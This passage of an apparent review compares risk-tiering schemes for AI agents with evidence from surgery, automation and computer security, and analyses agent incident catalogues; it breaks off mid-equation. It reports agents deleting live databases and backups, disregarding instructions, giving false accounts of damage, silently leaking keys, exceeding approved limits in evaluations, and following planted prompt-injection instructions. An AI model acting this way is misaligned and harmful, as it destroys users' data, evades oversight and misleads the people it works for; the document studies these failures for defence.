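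At A1 an agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it, and at A2 it only gives advice. An A3 agent carries out whole workflows under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise limited in the damage they can do. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. The order of the bottom two levels is debatable, because an A1 agent can act while an A2 agent can only advise.

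They describe two deployments. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Its agents are each at C3, but together they can pursue a goal through several steps, so the system is at C4. The company limits it to A3 because a careless repair could corrupt other data. The company was willing to let it act at all because staff can check its output against the true data and reverse its repairs. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has C3 abilities but only A2 permission, because wrong advice about equipment could endanger people and nobody can undo a bad choice once the equipment is down a well.

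Both decisions sound sensible, but Zheng and colleagues report no outcomes to support their claim that the deployments demonstrate the framework's "effectiveness in managing risk". They do not say how many harmful repairs the supervisors stopped or how often the engineers caught bad advice. The risk judgement also comes from the questionnaires, so the permission level records a judgement that someone has already made. Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how assignments vary between applications to future work. The company already has trained risk advisers and a dashboard of its AI projects, so it could test agreement by having two advisers grade the same projects separately.

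### Twelve scores and three tiers

ARC, the method by Liu and colleagues, uses a questionnaire to assign an agent a risk tier. The assessor selects one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include the actions it can take, the systems it reaches, the sensitivity of its data, how many people a failure would affect and whether anyone could reverse the failure. A single 3, or autonomy level 5, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. If the highest score is 2, the tier is medium. Low-risk agents need measures such as documentation and logs. Medium-risk agents also need measures such as a kill switch, and high-risk agents may need outside validation and board approval.

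Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that several low scores could not offset one serious danger, which is a good principle for an agent that poses such a danger. They also calculate an average, which they say separates low from medium risk, but it never changes the result. An agent that scores 1 on everything averages exactly 1, and any higher score already moves it up a tier.

The rule also makes the tiers very uneven. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores give 531,441 combinations. Only one falls in the low tier, 4,095 fall in the medium tier, and the remaining 99% fall in the high tier. Real agents are not spread evenly over the combinations, but the seven example profiles show the same tendency: four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. Even a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is medium-risk, because it retains information from the current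 session and reads internal code.

Liu and colleagues present these profiles as illustrations and name subjective scoring as a main limitation. Their profile of an agent that executes purchases and payments shows how large the problem is. It gives the agent a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise, although the scoring guide gives a 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions. The payments agent ends up in the medium tier, below a high-tier agent that only advises people but handles regulated data.

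### Sliding scales instead of boxes

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, think fixed categories are insufficient on their own, because an agent can change while its label stays the same. If a hospital installs a system that only advises doctors, and the doctors gradually stop overruling it, the system effectively makes the decisions. Engin and Hand would track such changes on three continuous dimensions: who decides, how independently the system works and who answers for the results. The hospital could, for instance, measure how often doctors override the advice and tighten oversight when the rate falls below a threshold.

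They would keep categories but define them by thresholds on these dimensions, and regulators could move the thresholds as evidence accumulates. They compare this with body mass index, where cut-offs at 25 and 30 define "overweight" and "obese", and with credit scoring, where lenders tighten their thresholds in a recession. They concede that moving the thresholds too often would leave firms unsure what the rules require. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, similarly proposes a multi-dimensional version of Amazon Web Services' four-step scale for agents.

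Lenders learn which borrowers defaulted and can adjust credit scores accordingly, but Engin and Hand have no comparable record of harm by agents. They state that their paper involves no empirical data, and acknowledge that developing validated measures of the three dimensions still requires extensive research. Without outcome data, a continuous score is more precise than a tier but no better supported. It would still make changes easier to notice, which is useful for an agent that gains tools one at a time.

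### The mail agent under three schemes

The earlier example of the office manager's mail agent can show how much the choice of scheme matters. The agent has a $1,000 limit on payments made without approval, and we now assume that the mailbox also contains customers' account details.

Under Feng and colleagues' roles, the agent is at level 4 because the manager is an approver. Under ARC's scoring guide, it is high-risk because nobody can recall its sent messages and it can pass data outside the firm. An assessor who copied ARC's example of a payments agent would call it medium-risk.

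The third scheme, *AI agent risk classification*, comes from Roval, a company that sells software for tracking agents. The assessor scores data sensitivity, authority to act and the reach of a failure from 1 to 4, then averages the three scores. The mail agent plausibly gets 3 for confidential data, 3 for acting within set limits and 1 for serving a single user, which averages to 2.3, or medium risk.

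| Scheme | Result | What decides it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | The manager approves only larger payments | Approval for consequential actions |
| ARC, by its scoring guide | Highest of three tiers | The worst single score | Outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps the board's approval |
| Roval | Second-lowest of four tiers | The average of three scores | Certification and standard monitoring |

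Small differences in judgement change the Roval result. If the assessor counts the suppliers and customers who receive the agent's mail, the score for the reach of a failure rises to 4 and the average to 3.3. The agent is then high-risk and needs human approval for sensitive actions. The weights Roval suggests for financial firms have the same effect without changing any score. They give data sensitivity half the total weight, which raises the original average to 2.6.

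ARC and Roval also treat a single high score differently. An agent with full authority to act, but only public data and one user, averages 2.0 in Roval's scheme and is medium-risk. In ARC, one top score is enough for the high tier. Data on harm could show which rule works better, but neither scheme provides any. Roval does quote a rule by Thinking.inc that would give firms a reason to collect some. Under this rule, an agent qualifies for promotion after 30 days with an error rate below 2% and goes down a tier if the rate exceeds 5%. The rule doesn't account for how serious the errors are, and a 2% rate over 500 payments would mean ten wrong payments.

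Research on older scoring methods suggests that assessors will often disagree. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) describes work by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpreted the same verbal descriptions of risk very differently, even when given specific guidelines. It also cites Hubbard's analysis, in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. A review of 30 petroleum papers in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, lists the same clustering among the known faults of risk scoring.

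Clustering can make agreement look better than it is. If 75% of answers are split evenly between two points on a five-point scale and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, two assessors who answer at random in those proportions will agree about 30% of the time, compared with 20% if they used all five points equally. Anyone testing agreement should therefore report how much more often the assessors agreed than they would have by chance.

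### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many firms sort other risks with a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and loss on the other. Matrices are simple, familiar and especially popular where data are scarce, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

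A simple matrix might divide probability at 50% and loss at $50,000. Hazards above both lines get a high rating, those above only one get medium, and those below both get low. The firm lists three hazards for its mail agent over the coming year. Each hazard's expected loss is its probability multiplied by its loss.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
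| Late payments lead to penalties | 65% | $10,000 | $6,500 | Medium |
| A confidential contract goes to the wrong person | 40% | $35,000 | $14,000 | Low |
| The agent pays a series of forged invoices | 10% | $65,000 | $6,500 | Medium |

The misdirected contract has more than twice the expected loss of either other hazard, yet it is the only one rated low, because it falls just short of both lines while each of the others is well over one of them. The matrix ranks the contract incorrectly against both the late payments and the forged invoices, whereas a coin toss would rank each pair correctly half the time.

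This happens because the likelier hazards in the table are the less costly ones. Eight to Late (2009) explains that Cox found matrices could be worse than a random ranking in such cases, and adds that these cases are quite common. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks share a cell. In this matrix, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 gets the same low rating as the misdirected contract, though its expected loss is only $10.

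Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, objects that Cox's paper used a poor example, with badly defined categories of loss and no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better categories do help. With the lines at 30% and $30,000, the matrix would rank the mail agent's three hazards correctly. But the firm would have to know the probabilities and losses already to choose those lines, and then it would not need the matrix.

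Cox's proof about ranking does not apply directly to ARC or Roval, because neither scores how often the agent fails. That omission is a larger gap than the ranking problem. A mail agent that misdirects one message in ten gets the same tier as one that misdirects one in ten thousand, if they have the same permissions and data. At best, these tiers measure how bad a failure could be. Unlike risks can also share a rating, a problem that affects any score based on ranges, according to Eight to Late. In Roval's scheme, the mail agent's authority score could be the same whether its payment limit was $50 or $50,000.

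### Rationing scarce review

A scale can rank many pairs of agents wrongly and still be worth using. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices can mislead, especially when inexperienced or biased people fill them in, but finds them effective for getting quick results in a workshop. Firms with many agents and few reviewers also need quick results. Suppose a firm has 200 agents, ten of them with a serious flaw, and time for 20 thorough reviews. Reviewing 20 agents at random will find one flawed agent on average. If a crude scale puts 20 agents in the top tier, including five of the flawed ones, reviewing that tier will find all five.

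This is a good reason to use tiers, and it requires only that flawed agents be more common in the top tier than elsewhere, which is a weak form of the prediction test. That seems likely if the tier reflects whether an agent can move money or delete records. But the top tier also has to be small, because if most of the firm's 200 agents are rated high-risk, as is likely under ARC's rule, the reviewers still have to choose among them.

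The individual answers are often more useful than the total for choosing safeguards. ARC puts an advisory agent with regulated data in the same tier as a surgical robot, but the adviser mainly needs narrower access to data, while the robot needs protection against irreversible mistakes. A firm can base safeguards on those properties instead of the tier. The mail agent would then need approval for large payments, which may be impossible to recover, and narrow mailbox access to protect customers' details.

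## Evidence borrowed from medicine, automation and computer security

Checklists, human approval and limited access are all decades older than AI agents. Pilots were already supervising automatic systems, and programmers were already restricting what software could access. Researchers have measured how well several of these practices work, and their findings could support much of the advice on agents. But some of the findings are weaker than their reputation suggests, and agents differ in important ways from operating theatres, cockpits and office software.

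### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, who the patient is, whether antibiotics were given within the past hour, and whether any sponge or needle is missing.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded several hundred consecutive operations at each hospital, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded several hundred more. Deaths roughly halved between the two sets of operations.

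Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, treated this as a natural experiment and compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before the hospitals introduced the checklist and the three months after.

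| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (could be chance) |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (could be chance) |
| How the checklist arrived | Pilot sites, each with a local leader and management support | Pressure from public reporting |

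Both studies compare outcomes before and after the checklist without a control group, so their basic design can't explain the different results. Part of the difference is that Ontario's patients left less room for improvement. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate after it, and 61% of its operations were day cases. Even in the pilot, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been due to chance. But Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among Ontario's inpatients, so easy cases can't be the whole explanation.

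Supporters of the checklist blame the way Ontario introduced it. Gawande, a surgeon whose research team helped develop the checklist, argues in *When checklists work and when they don't* that many surgical teams were not using it. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but British hospitals had also reported near-universal adoption, and observers found that staff followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases. Bryce Taylor and three co-authors add, in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, that nobody audited Ontario's figures. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's hospital, where colleagues had to keep reminding some surgeons to take the checklist seriously. The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape, interviewed in AHRQ's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), thinks the checklist's real purpose is to make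 everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes much more than an order to adopt it.

In reply, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, complain that few critics considered the simpler possibility that the checklist doesn't do much. They point out that halving deaths is a larger effect than the checklist's items could produce together. Earlier research also suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Ontario's hospitals did make some effort, as 97 of the 101 used a special intervention or educational programme.

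The pilot's data give another reason for doubt. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and one hospital already carried out all six in 94% of operations. That figure did not change, yet the hospital's complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have improved teamwork there, which the researchers could not measure, or something unrelated may have changed. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study.

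Gawande also calls the Ontario study too small. Its 95% interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The interval rules out a halving of deaths in Ontario, but not a smaller, worthwhile benefit. Gawande cites one such benefit, an 18% reduction in deaths at 74 US Veterans Administration hospitals that trained their teams.

Later evidence also points to a moderate benefit. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) reviewed three meta-analyses, which all found that deaths fell by about a quarter, but rated confidence in their results as "critically low". Two randomised trials described in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* have flaws. In an Indian hospital, deaths fell but the total complication rate did not. In two Norwegian hospitals, total complications fell, but the researchers excluded the quarter of checklist operations in which staff had not followed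 the checklist. A sustained programme in South Carolina cut deaths by 22%, according to *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*.

The surgical checklist therefore probably saves some lives where hospitals work hard at using it, and fewer where a ministry only asks for reports. Most firms get an agent checklist as a download, so their position is closer to Ontario's than to the pilot hospitals'. A firm's statement that it follows the checklist is weak evidence that its staff do.

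The speed and number of an agent's actions also weaken the analogy. A surgical team can spare two minutes to run checks for each patient. If the office manager's mail agent took 200 actions a day and the manager spent two minutes checking each one, the checks would take six hours and forty minutes a day.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Research on automation is more directly relevant to human approval. Automation bias can make people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors in a simulated flight task. All the students had reliable gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared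 with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent it. People were most likely to stop monitoring a machine properly when other tasks competed for their attention, as they normally do for an office manager who approves payments between meetings. A checklist that only tells approvers to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help much.

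People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a manager reviewing an agent's requests missed harmful ones at that higher rate, and 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, the manager would approve three of the 10.

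Some of these misses are slips that people notice a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people change their previous answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that people still missed many rare targets in more realistic luggage images, even when they could correct themselves. A short delay between approval and payment would give the office manager a similar chance to correct a slip, but it would not help if the manager never recognised that a request was harmful.

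These findings apply to agents better than the surgical ones do, because they concern human attention, and people who approve an agent's actions have the same limits on attention as anyone else. The percentages carry over less well, because reading a payment request is different from scanning an image. Only experiments with people approving agents' actions can show how many harmful requests they miss.

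The real task could be harder than the laboratory one because planted instructions can mislead the agent. The students could check the aid's advice against gauges that were always right, but the office manager may see only the agent's own description of a payment. A forged invoice with hidden instructions could lead the agent to write a reassuring description. Approvers therefore need information that does not come through the agent, such as the supplier's account number from the firm's own records.

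### Where least privilege comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out least privilege as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and applied it to users as well as programs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. They compared it to the military's "need to know" rule. They based least privilege on experience in designing systems and did not measure its effect on losses.

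The argument applies to agents because it holds whether a program misbehaves through a bug, a misunderstanding or an attack. But the principle is harder to apply to agents because they choose their steps as they go. A programmer can usually list in advance the files that a payroll program needs, while a firm has to guess what an agent will need. The easiest way to avoid interruptions is to grant too much access.

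Least privilege also leaves a gap that programmers knew about long before prompt injection. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user who had no permission to change the billing file in that directory asked the compiler to save some output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

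A mail agent is in the same position whenever it reads a stranger's message. It needs to read contracts and send email to do its job, and those two permissions are enough for it to send a contract to an attacker. An agent may take instructions from any text it reads, whereas Hardy's compiler could be misled only through the few inputs it accepted. Narrow permissions still reduce the possible damage, and researchers can measure by how much by testing agents.

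### Security measures and insurance claims

Evidence on whether security measures reduce losses comes mainly from ordinary corporate networks. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that linked security measures to real incidents or losses. Reducing the number of ways into a network and installing security updates quickly were the measures most consistently associated with fewer incidents.

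Some of the most useful figures come from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared firms' answers to a questionnaire with their insurance claims. Firms that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Privileged access management, which restricts and supervises powerful accounts, came second at 2.92 and is the closest of Marsh's measures to least privilege. The figure was 2.23 for monitoring individual devices and 1.76 for staff training. In IBM's data on the cost of breaches, however, identity and access management ranked only twelfth among the factors that reduced costs.

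In Microsoft's data, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, cut the risk that an attacker would take over an individual account by 99%. But in Marsh's data on whole firms, it ranked last of eleven measures, at 1.44. Firms may have left some accounts unprotected, or Marsh's clients may have faced more skilled attackers. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure, and that rules requiring specific measures are unlikely to reduce risk. Their conclusion matches the surgical evidence and is a problem for any agent checklist that a firm can satisfy by answering yes or no.

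All these figures are correlations, and one of the studies shows how they can mislead. Among firms hit by ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step does nothing to restore locked data, so the firms that had it were probably better run in other ways, including their preparations for recovery. Careful firms may also restrict powerful accounts, so Marsh's figure for access management may partly reflect their general competence.

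An organization's size can affect how many incidents it has more than its safeguards do. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A firm that runs more agents should likewise expect more incidents, even if its safeguards are good.

Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, an insurer whose own report is among the 18 studies. This is less of a concern than it might appear, because the measures that came out best are mostly routine work by a firm's own technicians, and nobody, including Coalition, profits much from recommending them.

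These results apply only partly to agents, because agents can be made to follow instructions planted in what they read. Closing an unused entry point stops attacks through it, but a mail agent has to read incoming mail. Quick updates also protect agents less fully, because a vendor can fix a flaw in the software around the model, but no update reliably stops models from following planted instructions. The case for restricting powerful accounts applies better to agents, because the restrictions limit the damage after an attack has succeeded.

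### How forced password changes became standard and then forbidden

Password expiry is a warning against trusting safeguards just because they sound plausible. The US Department of Defense recommended regular password changes in 1985 so that a stolen or guessed password would work for only a limited time. Universities, companies and government agencies made the practice routine. Bill Burr, who wrote influential password advice for the US standards institute NIST in 2003, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had found little data on real passwords and had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s.

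In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter published what they believed was the first analysis of whether password expiry worked. Their university required a new password every three months and gave them scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts. They recovered as many as they could with standard cracking tools. Then, for 7,752 accounts, they tried to guess a later password from an earlier one by making the small changes that people tend to make, such as turning "dance#7" into "dance#78".

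With unlimited guesses, the attack succeeded for 41% of the accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker limited to a login page could get into 17% of the accounts with an average of fewer than five guesses. For people who had made such changes before, the success rate with unlimited guesses rose from 41% to 63%.

The study showed that expiry did much less than its supporters assumed, though the new password still kept the attacker out of 59% of the accounts. The sample also excluded accounts whose passwords had all resisted cracking, so it probably overrepresented people with weaker passwords. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without expiry, so they could not tell whether forced changes made people choose weaker passwords. Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues later surveyed users for *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* and questioned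 the common belief that forced changes have this effect.

The case against password expiry was therefore that it annoyed users a great deal for a limited benefit. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017. Its current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services from requiring them, although a service must still force a change if there is evidence that the password has been stolen. The ban came 15 years after the study by Zhang and colleagues and 40 years after the Department of Defense's recommendation.

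The lesson from password expiry does not apply to the keys that agents use to log in to other systems. Expiry helped less than expected because people have to remember their passwords, so they make small changes to the old one. Software can create a random key every hour, unrelated to the last. Short-lived keys are therefore a sensible way to limit the use of a stolen key, but they do not stop prompt injection, because an agent hijacked this way uses its own valid key.

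The expiry dates that Zeltser recommends for an agent's permissions are more like expiring passwords, because a person has to renew them. A manager may extend every permission without considering whether the agent still needs it, just as a user may add a digit to an old password instead of choosing a new one. A firm can check for this by counting how often managers remove or narrow a permission when it comes up for renewal.

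## What the incident records show

Incident records describe what AI agents have done, unlike the evidence from surgery, aviation and older software. They show which kinds of harm occur and sometimes which safeguards failed to prevent it. They can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

### Two catalogues

Kumar and colleagues published the Agent Incident Registry in September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records of events made public since 2022. Each record needed a working source and a quotation that established the event. One person assigned or settled the labels and a second person checked them all, but the second could see the first's labels, so the check does not measure how often independent coders would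 agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry distinguishes realised harm, in which somebody suffered a real consequence, from proof that harm is possible. It also records how each event became public:

| Route to publication | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
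| Product flaw disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records come from people who were looking for flaws, and almost none of those records involve harm. Across all records, 38% involve realised harm, but that share depends mostly on how many of these people publish their findings. A single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and none of the 75 involve realised harm.

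The second catalogue is ROGUE-AI, which Wang and colleagues built in November 2026 as the basis for reconstructing incidents. AI agents did most of the work, searching the web for incidents first reported since January 2025 and comparing each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account. Of 253 incidents, they confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected details in another 76. The final catalogue contains 199 verified incidents, selected mainly by whether an action the agent chose had caused the harm. It excludes cases in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted.

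### Demonstrated attacks and real accidents

ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents include 28 from vendors' evaluations and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports. The remaining 161 form two groups with almost opposite causes:

| | Attacks demonstrated by researchers | Incidents with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 89 | 72 |
| Involved an attacker | 88 | 10 |
| Involved prompt injection | 76 | 2 |
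| Involved no attacker | 1 | 62 |

The first column is unsurprising because a researcher who demonstrates an attack has to act as the attacker. The second column is more informative and shows that in most of the incidents that hurt somebody, an agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 of the 72 incidents.

The most common cause was a wrong target (23 incidents), where the agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount. One agent sent away cryptocurrency worth about $441,000 after getting the unit of an amount wrong. The second most common was unchecked authority (21 incidents), where the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a serious step that would normally need a confirmation or a limit. For example, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts. In 10 incidents the agent overreached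 its goal, and in 7 it disregarded an explicit instruction.

These labels are reliable enough to show that most incidents had no attacker, but not to rank causes with similar counts. When another AI model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, it agreed about whether there was an attacker in 66. Even if all six disputed incidents involved an attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have had none. The model agreed about the cause in only 55, so the small gap between 23 and 21 incidents means little. The labellers also used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fitted, and its definition assumes that a human process would have included a check. The 21 incidents therefore show where a check was missing, but not that a person would have refused the action.

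Attackers play a larger part in the registry's records. Attacks in the wild caused harm in 92 records, and failures without an attacker caused harm in 87. Among the 336 records where a generative AI system acted, the figures are 44 and 34. Part of the difference probably arises because ROGUE-AI excludes malicious owners and counts attack campaigns separately. Even with the ten campaigns added back, 62 of its 82 incidents would have no attacker. Excluding malicious owners makes sense for a firm that wants to run its own agents safely, because the firm's checklist will not restrain a criminal's agent. The registry's broader count is more useful to a government concerned with all the harm that agents do.

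#### What this means for attack-first checklists

OWASP's list of ten risks opens with attackers who redirect an agent's goals. A firm that addressed only that risk would have little protection against most of the accidents in ROGUE-AI, because defences against prompt injection screen for planted instructions and these incidents contain none. If the office manager's mail agent misreads a decimal point and pays $10,000 instead of $100.00, a payment limit could help, but a filter for malicious emails will not. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the credentials for live systems out of the agent's reach and requiring a person's approval for payments and destructive commands. Both measures are already on most checklists and can work against accidents as well as attacks.

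Supporters of attack-first lists can reply that few attacks appear in the records because the defences work, and there is some evidence for this. When Wang and colleagues replayed twelve published injection exploits against current models, the models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. However, that resistance came from the models, so the result provides little evidence about the filters and other defences that a firm would add to meet a checklist.

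Attacks may also be harder to notice than a missing folder, because stolen data stay where they were. Of the 76 demonstrated injections in ROGUE-AI, 44 disclosed data, and a real theft of that kind might never be publicly reported. Attackers could also become more active as agents gain access to more money. Having only two recorded injections therefore doesn't justify dropping the defences, but it is a good reason to check whether a firm has spent as much effort on preventing wrong accounts, wrong folders and excessive permissions as on preventing injections.

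Incidents without an attacker also make up a growing share of reports. For 2025, ROGUE-AI has 13 eligible incidents without an attacker and 50 with one. For January to October 2026, it has 77 without an attacker and 59 with one. The increase may reflect wider use of agents or more press interest, and it includes vendors' own evaluations, so it doesn't show that any given agent has become more accident-prone.

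### Autonomy and harm

Among the registry's 336 records where a generative AI system acted, the share with realised harm is 8% for both assistants and agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. At first glance, these figures seem to support every checklist that assigns autonomy levels.

But the levels also differ in how their records became public. Most records about assistants describe flaws that researchers found before anyone was hurt, while most records about fully autonomous agents describe real attacks or accidents, nearly all of which involved harm. In the table below, "from the field" means real attacks and accidents.

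| Autonomy level | Records | With realised harm | From the field | With harm, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 23% |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 22% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 32% |

The share of records with realised harm rises steeply with autonomy, mainly because the share of records from the field also rises. Standardising removes this difference in how the records became public. For each autonomy level, it calculates the share with realised harm within each of the four routes to publication, then averages those shares using the same weights at every level. The last column applies this method to the 336 records. Kumar and colleagues applied it to the full catalogue of 487 and obtained 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. In both cases, most of the rise disappears, although fully autonomous agents still have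 the highest share.

This comparison does not show that autonomy is harmless. If fully autonomous agents do have more accidents, a larger share of their records would be accidents, and standardising removes that difference. The method estimates whether an autonomous agent's accident is more likely to be harmful than an assistant's, but a firm wants to know whether an accident is more likely to happen. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that comparing records within each route is not a causal adjustment.

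The figures for approval-gated agents are also very fragile because they include only one attack and one accident from the field, both harmful. Adding one harmless accident would cut the standardised share from 28% to about 22%.

The registry's autonomy labels are another problem. The registry assigns an autonomy level based on what the agent did in the incident, regardless of what its maker advertised, so an agent that should have asked for approval but acted alone doesn't count as approval-gated. This is a reasonable way to describe an incident, but it leaves some failures of human approval out of the category a firm would check to see how well approval works.

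In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from ROGUE-AI's, sorted 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy. Their collection includes many chatbots, and they don't use its counts to estimate how often each kind of failure happens. The useful difference they found between low and high autonomy was in what people could do about a failure. A journalist could close the window when a chatbot kept declaring its love for him, but a coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds, before the owners could stop it.

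This fits the idea that lower autonomy gives people more opportunities to intervene, though it doesn't show how often they would use them well. It also suggests that a firm should assess how quickly an agent can do irreversible damage, which its autonomy level alone doesn't show.

### File damage and the limits of review

Coding agents can change thousands of files on a user's computer, so they are a good place to look for failures of human approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. More than two thirds came from GitHub, where programmers post complaints about software.

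User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show which files the script will change. Some reports fall into both groups.

The two problems call for different remedies. If people switch approval off, a firm could ask for approval less often or prevent them from switching it off for dangerous actions. If the requests are uninformative, they need to be more specific, and asking less often won't make them clearer. The office manager needs to see "delete 214 messages from customers" rather than "tidy the inbox", which could mean almost anything. Neither group of reports shows how many harmful actions people stopped.

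Failures of the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than failures of review did. In 147 of those reports, existing restrictions did not prevent the damage. Sandboxes, isolated environments for running an agent's commands, were a poor fit in 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, so users turned them off. Others contained the agent, but it destroyed files inside the sandbox that it was allowed to change. Isolation limits how far damage spreads, so valuable files inside the sandbox still need backups or another form of protection.

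The incident reports show a clear need for backups. In 40% of those that say what happened afterwards, users could not fully recover what they had lost, and in another 29% recovery took substantial effort. Agents often give no warning after destroying something. Among reports that describe the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened and 11% gave a false account. In 8% of the reports that say whether the user was aware of the incident, the victim never found out, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key.

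Zhong and colleagues proposed a file system that lets users undo an agent's changes, so their categories emphasise the problems it addresses. An AI agent also produced the first labels for 190 of the reports, which the researchers then reviewed. Still, prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports, while the model's choice of a wrong action was a cause in 130. This agrees with ROGUE-AI's findings, although the two studies probably include some of the same incidents.

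### Isolation and stopping

More serious incidents have occurred inside AI companies, where researchers deliberately give agents difficult tasks. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 incidents in which agents exceeded their approved limits or tried to. Twelve happened in evaluations, and only one involved an agent in ordinary business use.

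Bouke divides the risk of each attempt into two parts:

e = a × b

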